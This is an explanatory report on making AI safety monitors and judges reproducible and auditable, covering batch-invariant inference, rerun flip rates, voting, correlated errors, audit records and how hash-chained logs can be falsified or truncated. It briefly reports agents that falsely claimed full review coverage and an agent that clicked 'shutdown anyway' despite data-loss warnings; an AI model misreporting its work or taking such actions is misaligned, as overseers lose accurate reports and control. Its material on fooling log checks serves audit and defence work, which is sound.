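The prototype has drawbacks for monitors. It pauses all other requests while it verifies, and it can't share a cached opening between requests, although many monitor prompts begin with the same long policy. It may also suit mixture-of-experts models poorly. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 45% of the fast tokens on Qwen3-30B, compared with 24% on Qwen3-32B, a similarly sized model without experts. They suggest that more tokens are discarded because small differences send tokens to different experts.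 When every request had to be repeatable, they found LLM-42 slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, while Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's mode in all but one test. The approach is clearly better when monitoring is a small part of a server's traffic, but its advantage is doubtful on a server that runs only monitors.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reduces the amount of checking. In five models, batching changed only 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens, counting up to the first difference in each answer. These changes usually occurred where the top two scores were close, so MarginGate checks a token only if the gap between those scores is below a threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, it checked 18.56% of tokens and still made every test answer repeatable. This added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for checking every token.

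MarginGate's advantage over checking every token disappears when a model's top candidate tokens often have close scores. On a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, it had to check half the tokens and added 84.5% overhead, compared with 72% for checking all of them. Part of that overhead comes from the prototype's slow correction method. MarginGate's guarantee is also weaker than LLM-42's, because Chu and colleagues chose each threshold by testing and didn't prove that it was high enough. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest rounding differences they measured implied a threshold of about 1.8, but some answers still varied at 2.0, so they raised it to 4.0. On a new input, rounding could still change a token whose margin is above the threshold. They tested only temperature zero and models without mixture-of-experts layers.

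### Controlling the batch or the choice of kernel

Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided the batch always has the same shape. Zhao and colleagues use this in CoRun, which processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256 places, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. When there are few requests, most of the 256 places hold dummy tokens, which wastes computation. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places. It would therefore suit a monitor that constantly receives many cases better than one that receives a case occasionally.

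*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompts together in one batch but gives every request a row of fixed width. Its faster version took 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch and ran more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Repeatability is guaranteed only while the batch size stays fixed, so an auditor who reran the case with a different batch size might get a different answer.

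Xin and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the serving program chooses kernels. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, but the program switches between them, or changes their settings, as the batch size changes. When only the load changed, SGLang's standard mode gave different answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. The team's system, Detent, analyses the code that chooses the kernels and settings, finds the smallest set of values through which the batch can affect that choice, and fixes those values before the server starts. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard mode, in the set-up where the built-in modes took up to ten times as long.

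If others can reproduce this result, most of the slowdown in the table comes from how vLLM and SGLang achieve repeatability, not from repeatability itself. But Detent needs tuning. Settings chosen for one kind of traffic made another kind take up to 4.17 times as long, and the operator has to repeat the analysis for each new deployment or version of the serving program.

### When several GPUs share the model

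Large models often need more than one GPU. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes part of each sum, and the GPUs then combine the parts. Moving a monitor from two GPUs to four therefore changes the order of addition, even if every kernel is batch-invariant.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by always adding in the same tree. With eight partial sums, the pattern would be

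((s₁ + s₂) + (s₃ + s₄)) + ((s₅ + s₆) + (s₇ + s₈))

One GPU can compute the whole expression. Two GPUs can each compute one half and then add the halves, and four can each start with one pair. In every case the same numbers are added in the same order, so the rounding is identical.

The team tested Qwen3-8B with three batch sizes on one, two, four and eight GPUs, using a fixed seed. Across these twelve set-ups, ordinary kernels produced an average of twelve different answers to each problem from the AIME 2024 competition. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to 7.87, and adding the tree reduced it to one. On four GPUs, the complete method took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary inference, with the tree accounting for between 5 and 30 percentage points of the increase. Zhang and colleagues have not yet extended the method to the compressed number formats that many operators use to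 save memory.

This matters when an auditor has fewer GPUs than the company, or when the company moves the monitor to a server with more GPUs. A company that always runs its monitor on the same number of GPUs doesn't need it.

### Making near-ties rarer

The methods described so far aim to remove the effect of the batch completely. An operator can also make flips less frequent by using more precise arithmetic or retraining the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared number formats on a small Qwen model. Running it in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed 320 of 32,640 token choices in bfloat16 and none in FP32. They estimate that FP32 takes about twice the memory and computation. FP32 does not guarantee identical outputs, since a few answers in the tests by Yuan and colleagues still diverged when using it.

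The same study then trained a model to leave a wider gap between its top two scores, z₁ and z₂. To the usual training loss, which rewards predicting the right token, it added the penalty

λ · max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

The penalty is zero once the gap exceeds the margin m, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The researchers set m to twice a nearly worst-case rounding shift, because rounding can lower the first score and raise the second at the same time.

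Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same school maths problems, the penalty cut the number of flipped tokens from 197 to 128. The share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at gaps just as wide as before, so a checker such as MarginGate would still need about the same threshold. The benefit disappeared on programming tasks, and the method made some other models worse at small margins. The researchers could train only models with fewer than half a billion parameters, so the penalty's effect on a full-sized monitor is unknown.

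The method has another disadvantage for a monitor. The penalty increases the lead of whichever token is already ahead, even if that token is wrong. A monitor trained this way might give the customer file a firm "block" or "allow" when it would otherwise have shown that the case was close.

The study also shows how a test can miss the problem. With 512-token texts, batching did not change one model's scores at any batch size tested. With 384-token texts, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the model's top two scores at more than half the steps. A company that tested its monitor only on 512-token cases would wrongly conclude that the monitor's verdicts did not depend on the batch.

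### Recording the batch instead of controlling it

An auditor can sometimes reproduce a past verdict exactly by rerunning the monitor with the same batch size, even if the monitor's output depends on the batch. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), reruns on unmodified serving software gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size were all the same. The text of the other requests in the batch never affected the results. The server therefore only needs to log one extra number, the batch size, each time it runs the model, and can keep using its fastest kernels.

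This would let the auditor reproduce the block on the manager's email. It would not help the IT department with retries, because a second attempt could still land in a different batch and get a different verdict. Batch-invariant inference deals with both problems but costs more.

Any of these methods can fail if the server uses one of the rare kernels that add numbers in the order they arrive. Cankaya found that repeated runs diverged even under identical conditions with one such kernel, which vLLM can use for certain compressed models. Qi and colleagues had a similar problem with Nvidia's cuDNN attention software on an H100. One prompt, run alone on the GPU at temperature zero, produced different texts on repeated runs until they disabled that software. They did not establish the cause. An operator therefore needs to test the exact combination of model, number format and kernels that the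 monitor will use.

### Changes that exact inference does not cover

Zhao and colleagues say their guarantee does not extend to other hardware, kernel versions, number formats or numbers of GPUs. Zhang's tree removes only the last of these limits.

New hardware is a problem because part of the order of addition is built into the chip. On Nvidia's A100, one basic circuit adds eight products to a running total in a single step, and no software setting can change this. Cankaya's emulator works around the problem by reproducing every rounding step of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor. He tested it mostly on separate parts of a four-billion-parameter model, with one check of the complete model. An auditor might one day use an emulator to replay verdicts from GPUs that the company has thrown away, but someone would have to write and check an emulation for each chip and set of kernels.

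Software updates can have the same effect. Cankaya found that minor firmware differences left results unchanged, while major updates to Nvidia's kernel libraries shifted a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. After such an update, a monitor can still be deterministic but may return different verdicts than before. To rerun old cases, the operator has to keep the old software working.

If a provider retires a model, customers who rented it can no longer run it. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep the file indefinitely, but to repeat old outputs exactly, it also needs software and hardware, or an emulator, that perform the same arithmetic as before.

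Exactly repeatable inference also cannot reproduce a verdict if the input has changed, for example because the company has since added a sentence to its policy.

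## How often do model-based verdicts change on a rerun, and are repeatable ones sounder?

An operator without exactly repeatable inference has to rerun a monitor on the same cases to find out how often its verdicts change. Most of the detailed rerun studies test judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers or pick the better of two. Picking the better of two essays is a different task from deciding whether an email may leave the company, so a judge's flip rate is not an estimate of a monitor's. But judges and monitors both read long texts, apply written criteria, return one of a few verdicts and run on the same kinds of server.

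### Reruns of judges that compare answers

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. For each prompt in two public test sets, the judge compared an answer from one of ten models with a fixed reference answer and declared a winner or a tie. The answers stayed the same across runs, so only the judge could vary. Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of the 45 possible pairs of runs in which the two verdicts differ, averaged over all comparisons. A change from a win to a tie counts as a flip.

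| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons) | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 (8,050 comparisons) | Pairs of runs that ranked different models in the top five on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 36% to 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 38% |

Gemini, the study's main judge, returned the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected of coin tosses. About half of these comparisons split seven to three or more evenly. The other judges had similar disagreement rates, between 34% and 40%, on the comparisons where their verdicts varied, so the judges differed mainly in how many such comparisons they had.

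The overall rankings were steadier. Gemini put the same models in its top one, three and five in every run, and no judge moved a model from beating the reference answers overall to losing to them. Haiku's top five changed often despite its very low flip rate, because two models were almost tied at the cutoff.

The true flip rates may be higher, because Ayyagari did not switch off the platform's caching and some reruns may have returned stored verdicts. This could partly explain the consistency of Haiku's verdicts.

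In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) found much more variation with a fixed version of GPT-4.1, also at temperature zero. The judge compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts. Across three identical runs, the outcome differed between two runs on an average of 21.2% of prompts. Only 2.0% went from a win for one model to a win for the other. The other changes were into or out of a tie.

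Yorke's figure is about four times Gemini's, partly because of the design. The two models were closely matched, so many prompts were near-ties. Each outcome also combined two verdicts, and a small change in either could turn a tie into a win.

Both studies used temperature zero. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1, 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the majority verdict for their task. This measure gives lower numbers than comparing pairs of runs. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, so some of the changes may be due to order rather than chance inside the model.

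### Reruns of judges that assess agents

A few studies have rerun judges on tasks closer to a monitor's. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had three judges decide whether agents had acted safely in risky situations. In one case, an agent took the words "done working" as permission to click "shutdown anyway", despite a warning that data would be lost. Each judge assessed 243 cases three times at temperature zero, and gave the same safety verdict all three times in 94.0% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the judge.

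In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 records of agents that had not reviewed everything they were supposed to. It decided whether each agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed full coverage. It gave the same verdict in all eight runs on 705 records (91.1%). On 43 of the other 69, the runs disagreed about whether the agent had claimed full coverage or only left out the gap. The manager's case depends on a similarly fine reading of what she asked for.

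Weng and colleagues tested safety judges with reworded policies and found that even identical reruns at temperature zero disagreed 0.7% to 6.8% of the time across five models. These studies suggest that a model judging agents' behaviour will change a few per cent of its verdicts on a rerun. A deployed monitor's overall rate could be lower, because most of the behaviour it checks is routine.

### Why an average says little about one case

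*BELLS-O* (2026) reran systems that screen prompts and answers for harmful content, five times each. Across 45 configurations, the standard deviation of accuracy was never more than 0.74 percentage points. Stable accuracy helps a company choose between products, but individual verdicts can still change. Suppose a monitor gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and on a rerun 40 of its right verdicts become wrong and 40 of its wrong ones become right. Its accuracy is 90% both times, but 80 verdicts have changed.

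Yorke's results show this kind of cancellation. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other. The overall score rose only from 52.8 to 54.0 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The manager's chance of getting a different verdict on her one email depends on how close her case is. Yorke used one of three runs to measure closeness and compared the outcomes of the other two. The outcome changed 43.4% of the time for prompts the judge had scored as an exact tie, and about 5% of the time for those with the two largest margins. People probably contest close decisions more often than obvious ones. If so, a monitor's average flip rate understates how often contested verdicts would change on a rerun.

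### What a majority vote can do

An operator can reduce this variation by running the monitor several times and taking the majority verdict. Suppose the monitor would block the manager's email on 80% of runs. Two single runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. With five independent runs, the probability that at least three say "block" is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.942

so the vote matches the monitor's usual verdict 94% of the time. Two separate five-run votes would still disagree in about 11% of attempts. Seven runs raise the 94% to 97%.

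Voting is much less effective when the case is close. If the monitor blocks the email on 55% of runs, a majority vote over five runs blocks it 59% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take about 270 runs.

Yagubyan drew smaller samples from each task's 50 real verdicts to estimate how many runs are needed. On average, the majority verdict of 11 runs matched the 50-run majority with 95% probability. Three runs were enough for the 14 steadiest tasks, but the other 15 tasks needed 15 runs to reach even 90% and did not reach 95% with 50. An operator who uses 11 runs for every case would therefore run the steady cases more often than necessary and the unsteady ones too few times.

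The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. On a server with exactly repeatable inference, five runs with the same seed give the same answer, so the operator would need to use five different seeds at a temperature above zero. If the operator records those seeds, an auditor can repeat the whole vote exactly.

Voting finds the verdict that the monitor usually gives, whether or not it is right. If the accountants' contract does cover the customer details, the email should go through, and a monitor that wrongly blocks it on 80% of single runs will block it 94% of the time under a majority vote over five runs.

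### Why several models may share one mistake

Using different models might seem to solve this, and a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 supports the idea. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether language models' errors are independent. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel holds about as much information as

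k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent voters. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be likely if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

These items were deliberately difficult, and the human readers disagreed on many of them too. But even when all the models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so unanimity was weaker evidence than it seemed.

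More capable models may not help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of the most accurate judges had an average correlation of 0.56, even though the models came from different companies. Mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones gave the highest accuracy of the combinations tested. A company that wants a second opinion on its monitor's verdicts should therefore check whether the second model makes different mistakes, since using a different supplier doesn't guarantee this.

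### Are the most repeatable judges more accurate?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero and measured the repeatability of 16 of them. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Its bias score was 0.192, where 0 means no bias and 0.5 means always choosing the same position. It came third from last on JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers.

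An operator who knows only that a monitor repeats its verdicts can't tell whether those verdicts are sound. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable without reading either answer. But a good judge can also be repeatable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 for repeatability and came second of the 21 judges on JudgeBench.

Yorke's experiment shows how choosing instructions for repeatability could go wrong. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 21.2% under the standard instructions. This fits the earlier finding that long reasoning gives a model more chances to diverge. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Yorke averaged the verdicts from both answer orders, so a judge that always favoured whichever answer came first would produce a tie on every run. Yorke did not establish that this was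 the cause, and had almost no correct answers to check the verdicts against. Either version could be the better judge, and an operator who chose the one with the lower flip rate would not know which it was.

A sound judge also has to change its verdict when something important changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small edits to the material seven judges were assessing. Some edits left the quality being judged unchanged, and others altered it. Judges that averaged 0.945 out of 1 for staying steady under the first kind scored only 0.319 for responding to the second. The manager's monitor should likewise keep its verdict when someone corrects a typo in her email and reconsider it when the recipient changes from the accountants to a stranger, but rerunning the identical email tests neither ability.

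### The same verdict for different reasons

A monitor can also repeat its verdict while changing its explanation. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They assessed each of 320 texts 90 times at temperature zero. For every question, the judge wrote a justification and then answered yes or no.

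The yes-or-no answers agreed more than 99% of the time on average. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each one, grouped matching evidence together and measured the share of runs in the largest group. The result depended heavily on the question:

| What the judge had to check | Share of runs giving the most common justification |
|---|---|
| The performance review has at most 200 words | 19% |
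| The career statement feels action-oriented | 35% |
| The review avoids corporate jargon | 76% |
| The review mentions at least two project examples | 96% |

A judge checking the word limit might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and answer yes both times. Both verdicts could be right, since a rough count is enough for a text well below the limit. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong. The low figure for "action-oriented" is also less worrying than it looks, because one run might cite the word "transform" and another "lead", and both could be good evidence. The strict grouping may also have separated justifications that differed only in wording.

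The word counts are a problem for an auditor, however, because at most one of the conflicting numbers can be correct. Shergadwala warns of a "trapped judge", which keeps returning "yes" on the basis of invented evidence. Its errors are harder to notice than those of a judge whose verdicts flip, because its record looks consistent. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything that code can verify, such as word counts, and keeping language models for questions of meaning.

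A block would be hard for the manager to act on if the reasons for it changed between runs. If the monitor flags the recipient's address on one run and the customers' balances on the next, she doesn't know whether to use a different address or delete a column.

### The same policy in different words

Rerunning a monitor also leaves its instructions unchanged, and these can affect its verdicts more than chance does. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of a prompt for deciding whether answers from six other models were harmful. The measured rate of harmful answers varied by up to 24.2 percentage points across versions, and by up to 20.1 points even among versions that differed only in surface wording.

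Zhang's figures are overall rates. Weng and colleagues looked at individual verdicts and also reran the original prompt, so their results can be used to directly compare how often verdicts change on a rerun with how often they change when the prompt is reworded. The last column is the sum of the first two figures, which is the total share of verdicts that changed when the wording did.

| Judge | Disagreement between identical reruns | Extra changes from equivalent rewording | Total |
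|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The two most repeatable judges were also the two most affected by rewording the policy. Gemini 3 Flash changed about one verdict in a hundred on a rerun, but nearly nine in a hundred when the policy's wording changed. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, and Haiku still had the lowest total, so its repeatability had some value. The figures also depend on the policy. When Weng and colleagues used a different one, GPT-5.4-mini went from being the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to the most sensitive.

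The judges responded to the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". But adding irrelevant details (version numbers and notes about a review committee) also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe".

Some of the changes under rewording might be excusable because the case was borderline. To separate these out, the researchers used agent records that people had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard, and counted a case as clear if the two labels matched. They called a flip "unreasonable" if it happened on a clear case after an equivalent rewording. Between 18% and 43% of flips were unreasonable, depending on the judge.

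These percentages are shares of the flips, not of all verdicts, and Weng and colleagues call them an upper bound. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front may make a different duty stand out without changing the meaning. Leaving out that type of rewording lowers the range to 15–34%. Some of the remaining flips must also be ordinary rerun variation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 31% of flips were unreasonable, although rewording changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning did.

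### How exact repetition can preserve an accident

Suppose a company's monitor blocks the manager's email on six runs out of ten at temperature zero, because rounding differences decide a near-tie between "block" and "allow". The company then installs batch-invariant kernels, and the monitor blocks the email every time. The new kernels could just as easily have made it allow the email every time, since the verdict now depends on the order in which they add numbers. The measured flip rate has fallen to zero, but the monitor is no better at identifying what the manager authorised.

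The company can also no longer learn from a few reruns that the case was close. It now has to find this out another way, for example by recording the probabilities of "allow" and "block", or by trying other seeds and equivalent wordings of the policy.

Changing a prompt's wording can also expose errors that an auditor would miss by only rerunning it. In one of the clear cases that Weng and colleagues describe, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request, but the judge called its behaviour unsafe on every run. When the researchers moved the policy's exceptions to the front, the judge called the same behaviour safe, although the exceptions were irrelevant to the case.

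## What has to be kept so that a decision can be replayed?

Suppose an auditor starts investigating the manager's blocked email in November, five months after the monitor stopped it. The auditor's options depend on what the company kept in June. A faithful copy of what the monitor received and returned is enough to play the decision back, but running it again requires everything that could have affected the output, including details few people would think to record, such as how many other requests the server was processing at the time.

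### A record of the blocked email

The table fills in such a record for the invented case, assuming that the company runs the monitor on its own servers.

| What to keep | Entry for the blocked email | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The manager's request, the email, the address and the spreadsheet as the monitor received it | Any rerun, or finding out whether the monitor saw the balances |
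| Policy text and version | Customer data policy, version 12, in full | Telling a misapplied rule from one that has since changed |
| Prompt | The monitor's instructions and the order in which they, the policy and the email appeared | Rebuilding the text that the model read |
| Model | A dated version name and a hash of the weights file | Knowing which model to run |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 48213 | Repeating the random draws |
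| Software and hardware | Serving program, number format, type and number of GPUs, batch size at each step | An exact match, or a way to put a mismatch down to rounding |
| Tool results | The supplier register returned "no current contract" | Telling a bad judgement from bad information |
| Raw output | The monitor's reasoning and final word | Playing back the reasoning, or noticing that a program misread it |
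| Parsed verdict | Block | Knowing what the company enforced |
| Score and threshold | "Block" had a probability of 0.62 and the cut-off was 0.5 | Seeing how close the case was, or whether a new cut-off would reverse it |
| Time | 3 June, 14:32:07 | Establishing which policy and contract were in force |
| Human override | None requested | Knowing whether a person or the monitor had the last word |

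The record has to start with the text that reached the model. The monitor may have received only the first 200 rows of the spreadsheet, and a link to the file would not show that. Somebody may also have edited the file since June. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, would reveal the edit because any change to the file changes the hash. But as Khatchadourian points out, someone who no longer has the original contents cannot tell from the hash what changed.

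For a rented model, the record needs to name a single snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) classes using a general name such as "gpt-4o" as a programming fault.

The log should record the sampling settings that the program actually sent. In Khatchadourian's study of financial agents, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests had left the temperature out, so the models ran at the provider's default. The raw output and the parsed verdict also need separate fields. When the program in the same study could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in the last option on its list, which was "investigate" for one task and "quarantine" for the other. The logs did not mark these cases, so nobody can now tell them from the models' own decisions. If the manager's monitor blocks whenever a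 program can't read its answer, a garbled reply and a reasoned refusal will look the same in a log that contains only verdicts.

Human approvals are also easy to record badly. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the log of the firm's authorisation server, which issues the actual permissions, shows no permission for that recipient and file. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy despite the recorded click. Neither log can show what the user thought they were agreeing to.

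Some of this information changes rarely and can be kept in a separate ledger. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes a ledger that links model versions, evaluations and deployments to the approvals and waivers behind them. The auditor could then find out who had approved the June version of the monitor.

### What counts as a match

After a rerun, the auditor has to compare the new record with the old one, and can compare only what both contain. Khatchadourian distinguishes several levels of comparison: the final decision, the set of tools called, the order of the calls, the calls with their arguments, and the calls with their arguments and results. Comparing only the final decisions might show that the monitor blocked the email both times. The auditor would have to compare the calls with their arguments to see that the monitor looked up the accountants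 on one run and a firm with a similar name on the other.

The choice of level matters a great deal in Khatchadourian's 2,957 recorded runs, which cover 12 combinations of model and task. Claude Sonnet 4, handling errors in financial data, was the configuration mentioned earlier that repeated its decision on 84% of cases but its tool sequence on only 26%. It used the same set of tools in every run on 56% of cases. On the other 44%, at least one run used a tool that another did not, so the runs may have rested on different evidence. When the same model triaged alerts about suspicious transactions, it repeated its tool sequence on only 44% of cases but used the same set of tools in every run on all 50 cases. Those runs differed only in the order and repetition of calls, which is more likely to be harmless.

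Runs that make the same tool calls can still reach different decisions. In three cases, every run of GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, called the same tools in the same order, but the decisions differed.

Missing fields can make runs look more alike than they were. One model in the study never called a tool, so it scored 100% for repeating its tool calls. A log that had lost every call would get the same score. Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), shows that a check for agreement can miss systematic omissions, presumably because the same gap appears in every run. The earlier study could not use the two richest levels because its program had rewritten the logs of cases where the decision varied, which an investigator would most want to read, and had left the tool results empty.

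The record of a rerun test should also state the number of runs, because more runs make a unanimous result less likely. Khatchadourian ran locally hosted models eight times per case and commercial ones three times, so the two groups' percentages are not directly comparable.

### When a log is enough to answer a question

A company can keep extensive records of a decision and still lack a fact that someone later asks about. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often simple checks miss such gaps. The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases built from eight kinds of agent record, including reasoning logs, signed delegation tokens and firewall logs. Each kind appears once in complete form and in seven damaged versions, including one that lacks the policy and one that gives conflicting names for who acted. The task in each case is to determine whether the record is enough to establish facts such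 as who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and with which version of the model.

A check that accepted any record containing a trace of the agent's steps wrongly classified the record as sufficient in 48 of the 64 cases (75%). A check for a signed or hash-linked ledger made the same mistake in 32 cases (50%), including every case that lacked the policy. Two stricter checks never made this mistake. One required four kinds of document together, and the other applied the validation rules for each type of record.

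These percentages depend on the mix of cases. Solozobov deliberately made 56 of the 64 records insufficient, so a check that approved everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. Synthetic cases can't show how often real logs fall short. Solozobov also built a scorer that examines each fact separately. It never wrongly called a record sufficient, but it classified only 56% of the individual facts correctly. The four-document checklist got all 64 overall answers right, so on this evidence the more elaborate scorer has no advantage in deciding whether a record is sufficient. The failure of the two weakest checks is still a useful warning to the auditor that the existence of logs establishes very little. The auditor should start from the questions and look for the field that answers each one.

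### What a hash chain can prove

Companies often protect a log by linking its entries in a hash chain. The hash of each entry rᵢ depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If somebody changes "block" to "allow" in entry 500, the hash stored for that entry no longer matches. If they replace that hash too, the hash for entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

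Anyone who controls the whole store can recompute every hash from entry 500 onwards, and the altered log will then pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation service for agents, acknowledges that this can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere. Removing the end of a log is even easier. The chain check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a filter for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, accepts a log without its last entries, or an empty one, because any entries that remain still form a valid chain.

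The usual remedy is to store the hashes with an outside party at regular intervals. In *Mandato* (2026), an external service timestamps checkpoints that each cover a batch of records. If the manager's company had stored a checkpoint this way on the evening of 3 June, it could not later change or delete the entry for her email without the auditor noticing. It could still rewrite anything it had logged since the latest checkpoint.

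A checkpoint doesn't help if the entry was already false when the program wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on a harness, the program that runs an agent's model, carries out its tool calls and writes the log. They gave the harness a hash chain and made it falsify its records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never written.

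Logs also lose information by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the unmodified harness, 19 included rejected replies of this or a similar kind.

Reading the log more carefully does not reliably catch such problems. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records. The best of three language models flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing the log with a second one worked much better. The researchers' test environment separately logged the traffic between the harness and the model, and a program compared this log with the harness's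 own. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

Zhao gives a general argument that a second account is necessary. Suppose the agent's operator writes the only record, and it lists three emails, all properly approved. The record would look the same if the agent had also sent a fourth email without approval and the operator had left it out, so nobody can conclude from it that every email was approved. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints do not help, because they only cover the entries that the operator chose to submit. A mail gateway that every outgoing message must pass through would record the fourth email.

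The argument relies on an accurate gateway log that the operator can't alter. In the manager's company, the IT department probably runs both the monitor and the gateway, so an auditor who distrusts that department would need a record kept outside it. If the model is rented, the provider may have one. In the test with 84 clean records, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' separate log byte for byte.

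### Checking an old output within a tolerance

Even with a complete and honest record, an auditor may not be able to reproduce the output exactly, because different GPUs or software round numbers differently. The auditor can instead test whether the recorded output is plausible given the stated model and seed, allowing for rounding differences.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed such a test. The auditor feeds the original prompt and the recorded answer into the model together. This gives the scores for every position in a single fast pass. It also prevents one early difference from sending the rest of the text in another direction, since the model always continues from the recorded words. The auditor then uses the recorded seed to recompute the random noise gᵢ for each candidate token and adds it to the token's score zᵢ, scaled by the temperature T. If r is the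 recorded token, its divergence is

δ = maxᵢ (zᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (zᵣ + T·gᵣ)

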